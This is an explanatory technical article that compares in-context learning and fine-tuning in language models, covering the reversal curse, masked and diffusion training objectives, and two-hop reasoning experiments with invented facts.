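# How facts given in a prompt and facts learned by fine-tuning behave differently in language models

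## What does it mean for a fact to be in the prompt or in the weights?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the sequence. The prompt and the weights determine the probabilities. The prompt, or context, is the text the model receives when it answers, including any documents that a search system has added. The weights are numbers inside the network that are set during training and stay the same while the model answers.

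A user can give a language model a new fact in the prompt, or a developer can train the model on it. Researchers have reported that this choice can affect how readily the model states the fact in reverse, combines it with other facts or abandons it when contradicted. These differences may reveal two kinds of knowledge, "retrieved" and "memorised", or they may come from something less fundamental, such as how the training text was written or how many times the fact appeared. To choose between these explanations, we need some idea of what happens to a fact in each case.

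### One fact, two paths

Take a fact that no model can have met, because it is made up: the capital of Drevonia is Kalmet.

When a user puts that sentence at the top of a prompt and then asks for the capital of Drevonia, the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two further vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the model uses an operation called attention. It computes a third vector, the query, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and takes a weighted average of their values. In symbols, the token receives Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value of token i and the weights αᵢ add up to one and grow with the match between the query and the key of token i. Because the keys and values for "Kalmet" stay available, the model can draw on them when it reaches the place for the answer,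 and again at every token after that. They also reflect the text that came before, not just the words themselves. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context or Knowledge* that the same question produces different internal states depending on the document before it. The model's own weights don't change during this process, so the fact is not available in a new conversation that leaves out the sentence.

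Using the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, applied the term mainly to tasks. For example, the prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, and the model continues the pattern for a new word. Here the term covers facts as well as examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a similar way, for any case in which earlier text helps a model predict later text.

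The other path is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. The first and much larger round of training, usually on text from the internet, is called pretraining. To fine-tune the model on the fact about Drevonia, the developer includes the sentence in the training texts. At each position the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the model gives "Kalmet" (treated here as one token for simplicity) a one in a million chance after "The capital of Drevonia is", the loss there is about 13.8. If it gives a one in two chance, the loss is about 0.7. The procedure then adjusts each weight it is training slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning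 in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity to minimise as the average of these losses over all positions in all training texts. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over the same texts.

After training, the text is gone and a later prompt contains only the question, so there are no keys and values for "Kalmet" to attend to, and a correct answer has to come from the changed weights. The weights hold no copy of the sentence that anyone could look up. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that researchers have not agreed on which methods best trace a prediction back to particular neurons or training examples. Strictly speaking, training made one token more probable after one run of words, which does not guarantee that the model can use the fact in other ways. For example,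 models trained on "A is B" do not automatically answer "B is A". *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) lists this failure, known as the reversal curse, among the limits of knowledge held in weights.

Ghosh and colleagues compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. A model can use facts in its prompt immediately, but it has to process the text again for each new conversation, and longer texts take more computation. Fine-tuning avoids this repeated processing, but each new body of knowledge needs its own round of training, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as slow and sensitive to its settings. Some methods mix the two approaches, for example by converting a document directly into a small set of extra weights.

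### Retrieved, memorised, inferred

Three labels for the source of an answer follow naturally from the two paths. An answer is retrieved if the model read it from the prompt, memorised if the model recalled it from the weights, and inferred if the model worked it out from other facts. ("Retrieval" elsewhere often means the search that fetches documents into a prompt, as in retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Producing a fact from the weights is recall.)

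The literature has no settled vocabulary for this. The most common terms are Augenstein's "parametric knowledge", for what the weights hold, and "contextual knowledge", for what comes with the question. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses "activation memory" for the stored keys and values, whereas *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, classes them as "parametric memory", though it notes that they usually last only for a session. The word "memorised" is even less settled, and according to *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025), earlier work never converged on one definition. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) split even verbatim memorisation into three kinds: reciting text that occurs many times in the training data, reconstructing text that is predictable anyway, and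 recollecting text that is neither. A model can count as having memorised a fact such as Kalmet if it can supply the fact without help from the prompt, even if it can't reproduce the training sentence word for word.

The label "inferred" differs from "retrieved" and "memorised" because it describes an operation on facts rather than their location. If we add a second invented fact, that Drevonia's parliament sits in its capital, we can infer that the parliament sits in Kalmet. The two premises may both be in the prompt, both be in the weights, or be split between them.

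A common scoring rule shows the difficulty. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2024) breaks an answer into sentences with one piece of information each, and counts a sentence as contextual if the prompt entails it and as parametric if it does not. If both premises are in the prompt, the sentence about the parliament counts as contextual, even though the prompt doesn't state it. If one premise is in the prompt and the other is in the weights, the sentence counts as parametric, even though the prompt supplied one of the premises. A wrong guess also counts as parametric. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses the same rule, explicitly to describe behaviour without assuming anything about storage. That seems the right way to interpret it.

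Chain of thought makes the distinction between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights even less clear. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the term in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) for a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. They elicited the steps by putting worked examples in the prompt, but a simple phrase such as "Let's think step by step" can also work, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Many current models write such steps by default. A fine-tuned model asked about the parliament might first write that the capital of Drevonia is Kalmet, then use that line to finish its answer. The fact came from the weights, but once written it is also in the context, where the model can attend to it much as it would to a sentence from the user.

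Even in the simplest case, the answer depends on both the prompt and the weights. In the Kalmet example, the fact comes from the prompt, since the name occurs nowhere else, but the weights compute every key, value and query the model uses to read it. A network with random weights could not use the same sentence, because the ability to read comes from training. *DySCO* (2026) describes one component of this ability, called retrieval heads. These are a small share of a model's attention units (under 5%) that focus on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to write, which lets it copy from a long prompt. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues describe this learning as two loops. The outer loop is training on many documents, which produces the ability to adapt to a new document, and the inner loop is that adaptation.

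If we delete the sentence and ask the fine-tuned model the question, the fact has to come from the weights. The answer still depends on how the question is worded, because the weights produce output only in response to a prompt. Jiang (2019) pointed out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model may fail on one phrasing and succeed on another, so any given prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model knows.

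Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, build this dependence into their definitions. They put each question to a model several times and compute g = c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. A model encodes a fact if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one task that recreates the context in which the fact originally appeared, such as the source text cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if g exceeds 0.5 on every one of four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed. A model could therefore encode Kalmet and not know it. If a model encodes a fact but does not know it even when allowed to write out intermediate steps, they call this a recall failure. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, compare such failures to a person being unable to recall a word until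 someone supplies its first sound. Their equivalent cue for a model is the first token of the answer, such as "Kal". This cue is part of the context and gives some information about the answer, so a completion of "Kalmet" does not by itself prove that the weights held the name.

We can define the labels by what the answer depends on. An answer is retrieved if changing the sentence in the prompt changes the answer to match. It is memorised if the model still gives it without the sentence, but a copy that had never trained on the fact would not. These definitions work for Kalmet, but they fail when either source would have been enough, which is the normal situation with real facts. Afendulev and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". If the model answers "Paris", the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the prompt or the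 weights. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, call the sources of a model's knowledge "potentially entangled" for this reason.

### Invented facts and matched comparisons

Experimenters avoid the Paris problem by making facts up. If no text about Drevonia exists, pretraining cannot have taught the model its capital, and the experimenter controls every time the model sees the fact. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses fictional celebrities from an earlier dataset and nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It also uses a hierarchy of animals and objects that keeps the real structure but replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with short invented words.

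A model can sometimes guess even an invented fact. If the capital had been Drevonia City, a model might have named it without ever having seen the fact. Researchers can check for this by asking the model the test questions before giving it the facts, whether in the prompt or by fine-tuning. If it does better than chance, something has leaked or the questions are too easy. Gu and colleagues instead use real questions and small models whose pretraining texts are public, so they can search those texts for the answers, which is impossible for most commercial models.

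Using invented facts limits what an experiment can show. The weights already hold thousands of related facts about France but none about Drevonia, and a few passes of fine-tuning are a poor substitute for years of web text that mentions Paris in many different ways. Results about Kalmet therefore apply to newly trained facts, and extending them to facts from pretraining needs separate evidence.

Once the facts are under control, the natural experiment is a data-matched comparison, in which a model gets the same texts once in the prompt and once as training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, for example, join the training documents together, place them in the prompt and ask the same questions they ask the fine-tuned model. This holds constant the facts, their wording and the starting model. Otherwise, a difference between the two paths could be due to one of them having better material.

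The comparison is still unequal in some ways. Fine-tuning goes over the texts many times, while a prompt usually contains them once. A large dataset may also have to be cut to fit in the prompt, and Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues keep only an eighth of the documents for their largest datasets. Ghosh and colleagues find it hard to equalize computation, because fine-tuning uses it during training and in-context learning uses it when answering, so they run each method at its own best settings instead. They also object to comparing raw probabilities across the two methods, since both the prompt and the weights differ. Instead, they test within each method whether the model gives correct strings a higher probability than similar incorrect ones. For Drevonia, that would mean comparing the probabilities of Kalmet and some other city under fine-tuning, doing the same with the prompt, and then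 comparing the two results.

### Four tests for a behavioural signature

A behavioural signature is a pattern in a model's answers that supposedly shows how the model acquired a fact. One candidate is failing to reverse a fact, and another is giving the same answer even when contradicted. Below, we judge each candidate by four tests of our own, which are not an agreed standard in the field.

1. Does the pattern appear when only the path differs? Comparing Kalmet in a prompt with Paris from pretraining cannot settle this, because the two facts differ in almost everything. A data-matched comparison can, within the limits above.

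2. Does it survive changes in how the training text is written? A developer could train a model on one bare sentence about Kalmet, or on a travel guide, a news report and a quiz that all mention the city, some of them before they mention Drevonia. If the pattern disappears with the richer material, it belonged to the text and not to storage in the weights.

3. Does it follow the path, and not exposure or plausibility? Exposure is how often the model has met the fact, and plausibility is how well the fact fits with everything else the model has learned. A fact that occurs once in the training data and one that occurs ten thousand times may both end up in the weights. A pattern that separates those two from each other as sharply as it separates trained facts from prompted ones is probably a measure of exposure.

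4. Can it classify a single answer? A difference between averages may be real and still be of little use for this. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a pattern occurs in 90% of answers from training and 30% of answers from the prompt. If both kinds of answer are equally common, an answer that shows the pattern comes from training three times in four. If answers from the prompt are nine times as common, as they might be in a product built on document search, the same pattern points to training correctly only one time in four.

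## Why can a model reverse a fact it reads but not one it was trained on?

The reversal curse is the first candidate for a behavioural signature. A model trained on the sentence about Drevonia may be unable to name the country whose capital is Kalmet, although it answers easily if the sentence is in the prompt. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and reported the experiment that later work builds on.

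### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a name and a description meant to fit only one person, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. With 30 paraphrases for each fact and order, the training set came to 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on it, then tested them with questions and sentence openings that were not in the training set.

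The largest model, with 175 billion weights, did well when the test kept the order of the training text. If the description had come first in training, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. If the name had come first, it reproduced the description 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the test reversed the order, these scores fell to 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

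A model could score near zero and still have learned something, since training might raise the probability of the right name without making it the model's first choice. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training set. They found no significant difference in 12 runs, three for each model size. In one run of the largest model, the correct name averaged −10.47 and a random name −10.28. Changing the training settings, using Llama models and training on a larger set of 40,000 documents did not help either. They also trained Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question, instead of on facts about celebrities. The models scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first.

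An appendix reports the same test with the facts in the prompt. Each prompt contained three worked examples, one invented fact in one order, and a question that needed the other order. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored 100% on facts that put the name first and 96.67% on facts that put the description first. The three larger models scored 100% on both. So even the smallest model could reverse facts in its prompt, although a model 500 times its size could not reverse facts it had learned in training.

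The two tests also differ in difficulty. The prompt included worked examples and put the answer a line above the question, whereas the fine-tuned model had to choose among dozens of celebrities without help. The later data-matched comparison by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues removed much of this difference.

### What next-token training strengthens

When a model is trained on the sentence "The capital of Drevonia is Kalmet", the loss at the last position is −log P(Kalmet | The capital of Drevonia is), and each update raises that probability. Completing the reverse statement, "Kalmet is the capital of", depends on P(Drevonia | Kalmet is the capital of), which does not appear in the loss. Kalmet is the last word of the training sentence, so the model never predicts any of the sentence's words after Kalmet.

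Training does teach the model to predict "Drevonia", but from the words "The capital of". This makes the model more likely to say "Drevonia" in general, without connecting it to Kalmet. If a developer trained a model on 30 invented countries, all 30 names would become more likely in the same way, so the right comparison for a reversal test is a random name from the same training set.

The rules of probability don't require a model that learns a fact in one direction to learn it in reverse. "The capital of Drevonia is Kalmet" and "Kalmet is the capital of Drevonia" are different strings, and a model can give one a high probability and the other a low one without contradiction. Training on one direction could still improve the other as a side effect, because all predictions share the same weights. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang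 and colleagues, 2024) showed why this need not happen, starting with a model small enough to analyse completely.

Their model sees one token, x, and predicts the next, y. It gives y the score xᵀΘy, where x and y are vectors and Θ is a table of weights. In the simplest case, each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the score for token j after token i is the entry Θᵢⱼ. Training on the pair (i, j) raises Θᵢⱼ and lowers the other entries in row i. The reverse prediction uses Θⱼᵢ, which is in row j, and the update doesn't change that row. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and every entry starts at zero, so the forward and reverse probabilities both start at 0.001. Training raises the forward probability towards 1, while the reverse probability stays at 0.001.

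In a more realistic version the vectors are random, so an update to one association slightly disturbs the others. The training set also contains many other pairs in both orders, which gives the model a chance to learn that pairs are reversible. It still fails. If L is the loss on the training pairs and Lʳᵉᵛ the loss on the one reversed pair left out, then at every time t

Lʳᵉᵛ(t) / Lʳᵉᵛ(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

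where ε can be as small as we like if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reversal loss at no less than 93% of its own. Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers with one layer, under simplifying assumptions. For deeper models they relied on experiments. Berglund and colleagues had already sketched a version for large models: an update on "A is B" may change the internal representation of A so that it contains information about B, but nothing in the loss calls for the matching change to B.

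A model can use a fact in its prompt in either direction because the whole fact comes before the question. Suppose the model reads "The capital of Drevonia is Kalmet. Kalmet is the capital of" and has to continue. The final position can attend directly to "Drevonia", even though the model computed the key and value for that word before it reached "Kalmet", so they contain nothing about the city. The final position can also attend to the first "Kalmet", whose value can carry information about the country named just before it.

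How well a model reverses a fact in its prompt depends on its earlier training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families, then gave them prompts about new people, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Models trained on 2,000 families scored near 0%, while those trained on 10,000 families, with enough variety in the wording, scored 95%. An ordinary pretrained GPT-2 scored 6%, and reached about 99% after further training on 50,000 families. The near-perfect scores in Berglund's appendix therefore depend on what the models had learned in pretraining, perhaps helped by the worked examples.

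### Which facts have a reverse?

Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that if developers used a loss that treats both directions alike to make trained facts reversible, a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn "tall is John". The formula "A is B, so B is A" is shorthand, and it is often wrong when taken literally.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the problem more carefully. A model handles statements of the form aRb, where R is a relation between a and b, but has difficulty with bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. The reverse of "Tom is the parent of John" is "John is the child of Tom", and swapping only the names makes the statement false. For this reason, *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a benchmark from pairs of Wikidata entities and assigns each pair one relation for each direction. Some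 reverse questions also have several correct answers. A person has one biological mother, but she may have several children, so a model asked to name her child is still correct if it names a different child from the one expected.

A fair test therefore needs a relation with a known inverse and, ideally, a single right answer. The model must also have learned the inverse, because a model that had never learned how "father" relates to "son" would fail the reverse question for a reason unrelated to word order.

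### Order or meaning?

Zhu, Liu and colleagues designed their invented families to distinguish between these two explanations. The training text stated relations in both directions for most families, so that the models could learn how "father" relates to "son". For the test families, it stated them in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". The researchers then taught the models to answer questions, using only the families described in both directions.

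They could then ask about a test family in two ways. "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the order of the training sentence, with A given and B as the answer. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training sentence but reverses the order. The models answered the question about the son correctly more than 95% of the time at the best settings, while accuracy on the question about the father peaked at around 50%. If the models lacked the inverse relation, the question about the son should have been harder.

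Relations such as "friend" are their own inverse, so the model has no second word to learn. Reversing the order still hurt accuracy on these about as much as it did on "father" and "son". The training text also described people's jobs, in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and for jobs the gap between the two kinds of question almost disappeared.

The study attributes reversal failures to a bias in left-to-right decoding. The result for jobs suggests that training matters more than decoding, since the models also produced their answers about jobs from left to right, but the training text had put each name in both positions. The evidence is limited because all the text came from templates and the study did not measure the gap in a pretrained model. The peak of 50% is also far above Berglund's near-zero scores, so in this setting the wrong order made recall harder but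 did not prevent it.

### Training that predicts in both directions

If the missing signal is the cause, training with an objective that supplies it should let the model reverse facts. The obvious candidate is masked training, which hides some of the tokens in a text and makes the model predict them from the remaining tokens on either side. Given "The capital of Drevonia is Kalmet", the model sometimes has to predict "Kalmet" and sometimes has to predict "Drevonia" with "Kalmet" visible.

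Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared three ways of training. The first was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second was masked training of a model that attends in both directions. The third used a left-to-right model but put a copy of each text with blanks before the complete text, so that the model had to use the incomplete copy to predict the complete one. The training data showed most facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one. Models trained only with next-token prediction stayed near 0% on reversed questions, while the other two methods did better, as the table shows. In the table, "source" means the entity that comes first in the training sentence and is the answer to the reversed question.

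| Test facts | Masked training | Left-to-right training with masked copies | Source never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Berglund's celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, which is the most informative, Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the masking but never hid the source, so the model could attend to both sides of the sentence but never had to predict A from B. Accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets, so attention in both directions is evidently not enough without the right prediction target. The difference between the two middle columns is harder to interpret because, for the nonsense comparisons and the celebrities, both the model and the objective changed. The masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the left-to-right model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion.

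They also looked for signs that the successful models hold a fact in a single form that works in both directions. They recorded a model's internal state as it produced the answer to the forward question and to the reversed one, and the two states remained far apart. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from steps to other facts. In the left-to-right model, it could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. In the masked model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source. Both results fit a model that has learned a separate entry for each direction, although a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link between the entries.

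Hiding "Drevonia" in the training sentence teaches the model to recover it when "Kalmet" comes after it. This doesn't explain why the training also helps the model complete "Kalmet is the capital of", where "Kalmet" comes first. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) address this question in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Masked diffusion models are language models that start from a text of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order.

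In a one-layer model, a visible token B adds α · Y(A,B) to the score of A at a blank, where α is the attention from the blank to B and Y(A,B) measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A. Many current models encode position only in the attention scores, so changing a token's position affects α but not Y(A,B). Training the model to fill in A in "[blank] is B" raises Y(A,B), which can also help it answer "B is [blank]" as long as the blank still attends to B. Next-token training on "A is B" raises Y(B,A) instead and leaves Y(A,B) unchanged.

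Jeon and colleagues tested the account by changing only how a one-layer model encodes position. On sequences of ten tokens, accuracy on reversed questions was 11.5% with a method that adds position to the token vectors. It was 43.1% with RoPE, the standard method in current models, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. It was 99.8% with ALiBi, which only subtracts a distance penalty from the attention score. All three models were trained with the same masked objective and learned the forward direction almost perfectly. The objective therefore supplies the missing training signal, but the architecture affects how much of what the model learns from it carries over when tokens change position.

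The pattern also appears in full-size models. After training on facts about parents and children stated in only one direction, the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream answered 44% to 54% of the reversed questions correctly. Llama-3.1 answered 16% correctly in one version of the test and 7% in the other, and two Qwen models never exceeded 3%. One of these, Qwen-3.5, is a recent model aimed at reasoning, but the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little room for a chain of thought.

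The separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found with masked training are compatible with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe. The diffusion model uses the same evidence from B to A, Y(A,B), wherever B appears, but stores the evidence from A to B as a different number, Y(B,A). Masked training can teach both, but if it never hides A, it does not push Y(A,B) to grow, which is consistent with the zeros in the table.

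### Next-token training on different data

The reversal curse can also be remedied without changing the training objective. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept next-token prediction and added no reversed facts. Instead, they added an "identity bridge" of sentences with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

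Adding identity sentences could work because it changes which solution training finds when several fit the data. In the paper's one-layer model, training favours weight tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows of a table resemble one another. Consider a simplified two-by-two table whose rows stand for Alice and Bob as input and whose columns stand for Alice and Bob as output. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" puts a 1 in the cell from Alice to Bob. Putting any positive number x in the reverse cell would increase the norm from 1 to 1 + x, so that cell stays at 0. The identity sentences add a 1 from Alice to Alice and another from Bob to Bob. The norm is now √5, or about 2.24, if the reverse cell is 0, but only 2 if the reverse cell is 1, because the two rows are then the same. Training therefore fills in the reverse fact. The full proof also assumes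 that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite vectors, which in effect gives the model the inverse relation in advance.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 random pairings of names. When trained on the forward facts alone, the model answered none of the reversed questions. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy rose to around 50% only when they reworded these sentences as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times.

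That wording is close to a reversed fact. Alice is the answer to a question about a wife, and Bob is described but not named, so the wording provides some of the signal that the forward sentence lacks. The model can also learn a shortcut from it, repeating whatever name is in the question. Early in training it did this almost every time, naming Bob as Bob's own wife. Accuracy also depended on other details of the method. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long, and it varied between 12% and 55% with the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Still, the experiment shows that next-token prediction can lead to reversal when the data is right.

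### What a failure to reverse identifies

Masked models, like next-token models, store facts in their weights, yet they can reverse many of them. Storing a fact in weights therefore doesn't by itself prevent reversal. The failure comes from next-token training on text that gives a fact in one order, and other training objectives, and sometimes other data, remove it.

It is hard to tell from a reversed answer whether a model read a real fact in its prompt or learned it in training, because the order in which the training text gave the fact is usually unknown. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time, but it identified the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. They suspect that the training text rarely mentions the parent first, but they could not check because the text is not public. If they are right,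 whether GPT-4 can reverse a fact depends on how often the training text gave it in the reverse order, so a correct reversed answer would not be evidence that the fact came from the prompt.

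## Does a model draw more conclusions from facts in its prompt than from the same facts in training?

Reversing a fact requires only that fact, but many other conclusions depend on two or more. If the capital of Drevonia is Kalmet and the mayor of Kalmet is Oda Renn, a model needs both facts to answer "Who is the mayor of Drevonia's capital?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes one step from Drevonia to Kalmet and another from Kalmet to Oda Renn. Kalmet, which the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity.

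Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws such a conclusion from facts it saw only in training. Models usually do better when the facts are in the prompt. The size of the gap depends on the kind of conclusion, and some changes to the training data close the gap or even reverse it.

### The same texts by both paths

Lampinen and colleagues ran their data-matched comparison on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They counted a question as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than any of the other candidate answers. The prompt did not list the candidates. This test is easier than writing an answer from scratch, and a model that has learned nothing will still get some questions right.

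One dataset was Berglund's 3,600 documents about invented celebrities. Gemini had to choose which of four names matched a description. It chose the right name almost every time with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on it. Before fine-tuning, it was right about one time in four, as random guessing would be, so fine-tuning lowered its score.

The reason is that some of the other celebrities' names had come after their descriptions in training. This made the fine-tuned model more likely to choose those names in that position, whatever the description was. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards certain names as well as a missing link between name and description. If all the wrong names had come from celebrities whose names always came first, the score would probably have been closer to 25%, which is still far below the score with the facts in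 the prompt.

A second dataset contains 100 comparisons between things with nonsense names, each repeated in ten training texts with different openings, such as "Did you know that". The model had to choose between a correct reversal and its opposite, for example whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. It again did better with the facts in its prompt than after training on them, but by a smaller margin. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words had reduced the margin. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the score with the facts in the prompt dropped considerably. So the size of the gap depends partly on how well a model handles strange words in a long prompt.

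The third dataset has 69 syllogisms. One training text contains the premises "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model must then pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements about troff and yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, but the model did much better with the syllogisms in its prompt. The fine-tuned model also may not have reasoned its way to its answers. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model could assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because it associates those words. This shortcut fails for most kinds of syllogism. For instance, if some X are Y and some Y are Z, nothing follows about X and Z.

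The largest dataset is the hierarchy of animals and objects with invented names. It has 110 categories, which 2,200 short articles describe in varied styles. The wrong answers are difficult because each is true of some other category, so the model can't rule them out as unfamiliar. Lampinen and colleagues asked four kinds of question:

- On reworded versions of facts from the articles, the prompt had a small advantage.
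- On reversals, the prompt had a clear advantage, but the fine-tuned model also scored above chance.
- On syllogisms, the prompt again had a clear advantage.
- On held-out categories, the prompt had almost no advantage. The articles give only one fact about such a category, the larger category it belongs to, and the model has to work out everything else from that.

The above-chance reversals limit how far Berglund's celebrity results generalize. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may be able to answer that eagles are a type of bird by association, without reversing the sentence, because other articles mention that eagles have wings. An isolated fact, such as the capital of Drevonia, has no related facts that the model could use in this way.

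The result for held-out categories is harder to interpret. It could mean that long deductions are difficult whether the facts are in the prompt or in training. It could also be because Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because longer prompts confused the model. Most facts in the hierarchy appear in several articles and would usually survive this cut. The only fact about a held-out category could easily have been lost, and the model could not have deduced the answer without it.

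The experiments also cover only one family of models. Even within that family, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did better on some parts of the hierarchy, including the syllogisms, after plain fine-tuning than with the facts in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to small models being poor at learning from their prompts.

### Adding the conclusions to the training data

If a model can draw a conclusion when the facts are in its prompt, a developer can have it write the conclusion down and train it on that text. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the local version, they gave a model one sentence at a time and asked it to rephrase the sentence and state what follows from it. The prompt included an example in which "trillips are taller than zax" leads to "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, they gave a model the whole training set and one target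 document, and had it write out everything it could infer by connecting that document with the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original and new texts together.

This brought fine-tuning close to the prompt on the celebrity questions and above it on many of the hierarchy questions. Even the scores on reworded facts improved. The global version generally did best on the hierarchy, although the versions differed only slightly.

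Everything in the new texts follows from the original documents, but training on them changes what the fine-tuned model has to do. If the training data now includes "zax are shorter than trillips", a question about that reversal only requires recall. A model with the original facts in its prompt still has to find the right sentence among many others and reverse it, which may explain how augmented fine-tuning could overtake it.

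Splitting each article into separate sentences also improved the results when the data included the new inferences, but sometimes made plain fine-tuning worse. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a sentence if the preceding text already reveals the fact. For example, if the model already gives the next word a probability of 0.9, the loss on that word is only about 0.1, and the update to the weights is small. When a sentence stands alone, the model has to predict it from its weights.

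Augmentation therefore closes the gap in scores, but the model still draws the inferences in a prompt, before fine-tuning. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that augmented training data did not help at all with new knowledge structures on a semantic hierarchy like the one above. The paper's celebrity experiment omits augmentation because adding the reversals to the training data would reveal the test answers.

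### Two facts in separate documents

In Lampinen's syllogisms, both premises appear in the same training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied the case where the two facts come from different texts. They invented 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

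For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, once with a direct answer and once with an answer that included the intermediate step. The two-hop questions were meant to teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243 triplets, the data contained only the two single facts. With 30 paraphrases of every item, the training set had 68,580 question-answer pairs.

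Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data and asked them the two-hop questions about the 243 triplets. The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also answered most two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately.

For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the correct city with the loss after randomly shuffling the cities among the questions. The losses were almost identical throughout training, so the correct city was about as likely as a shuffled one.

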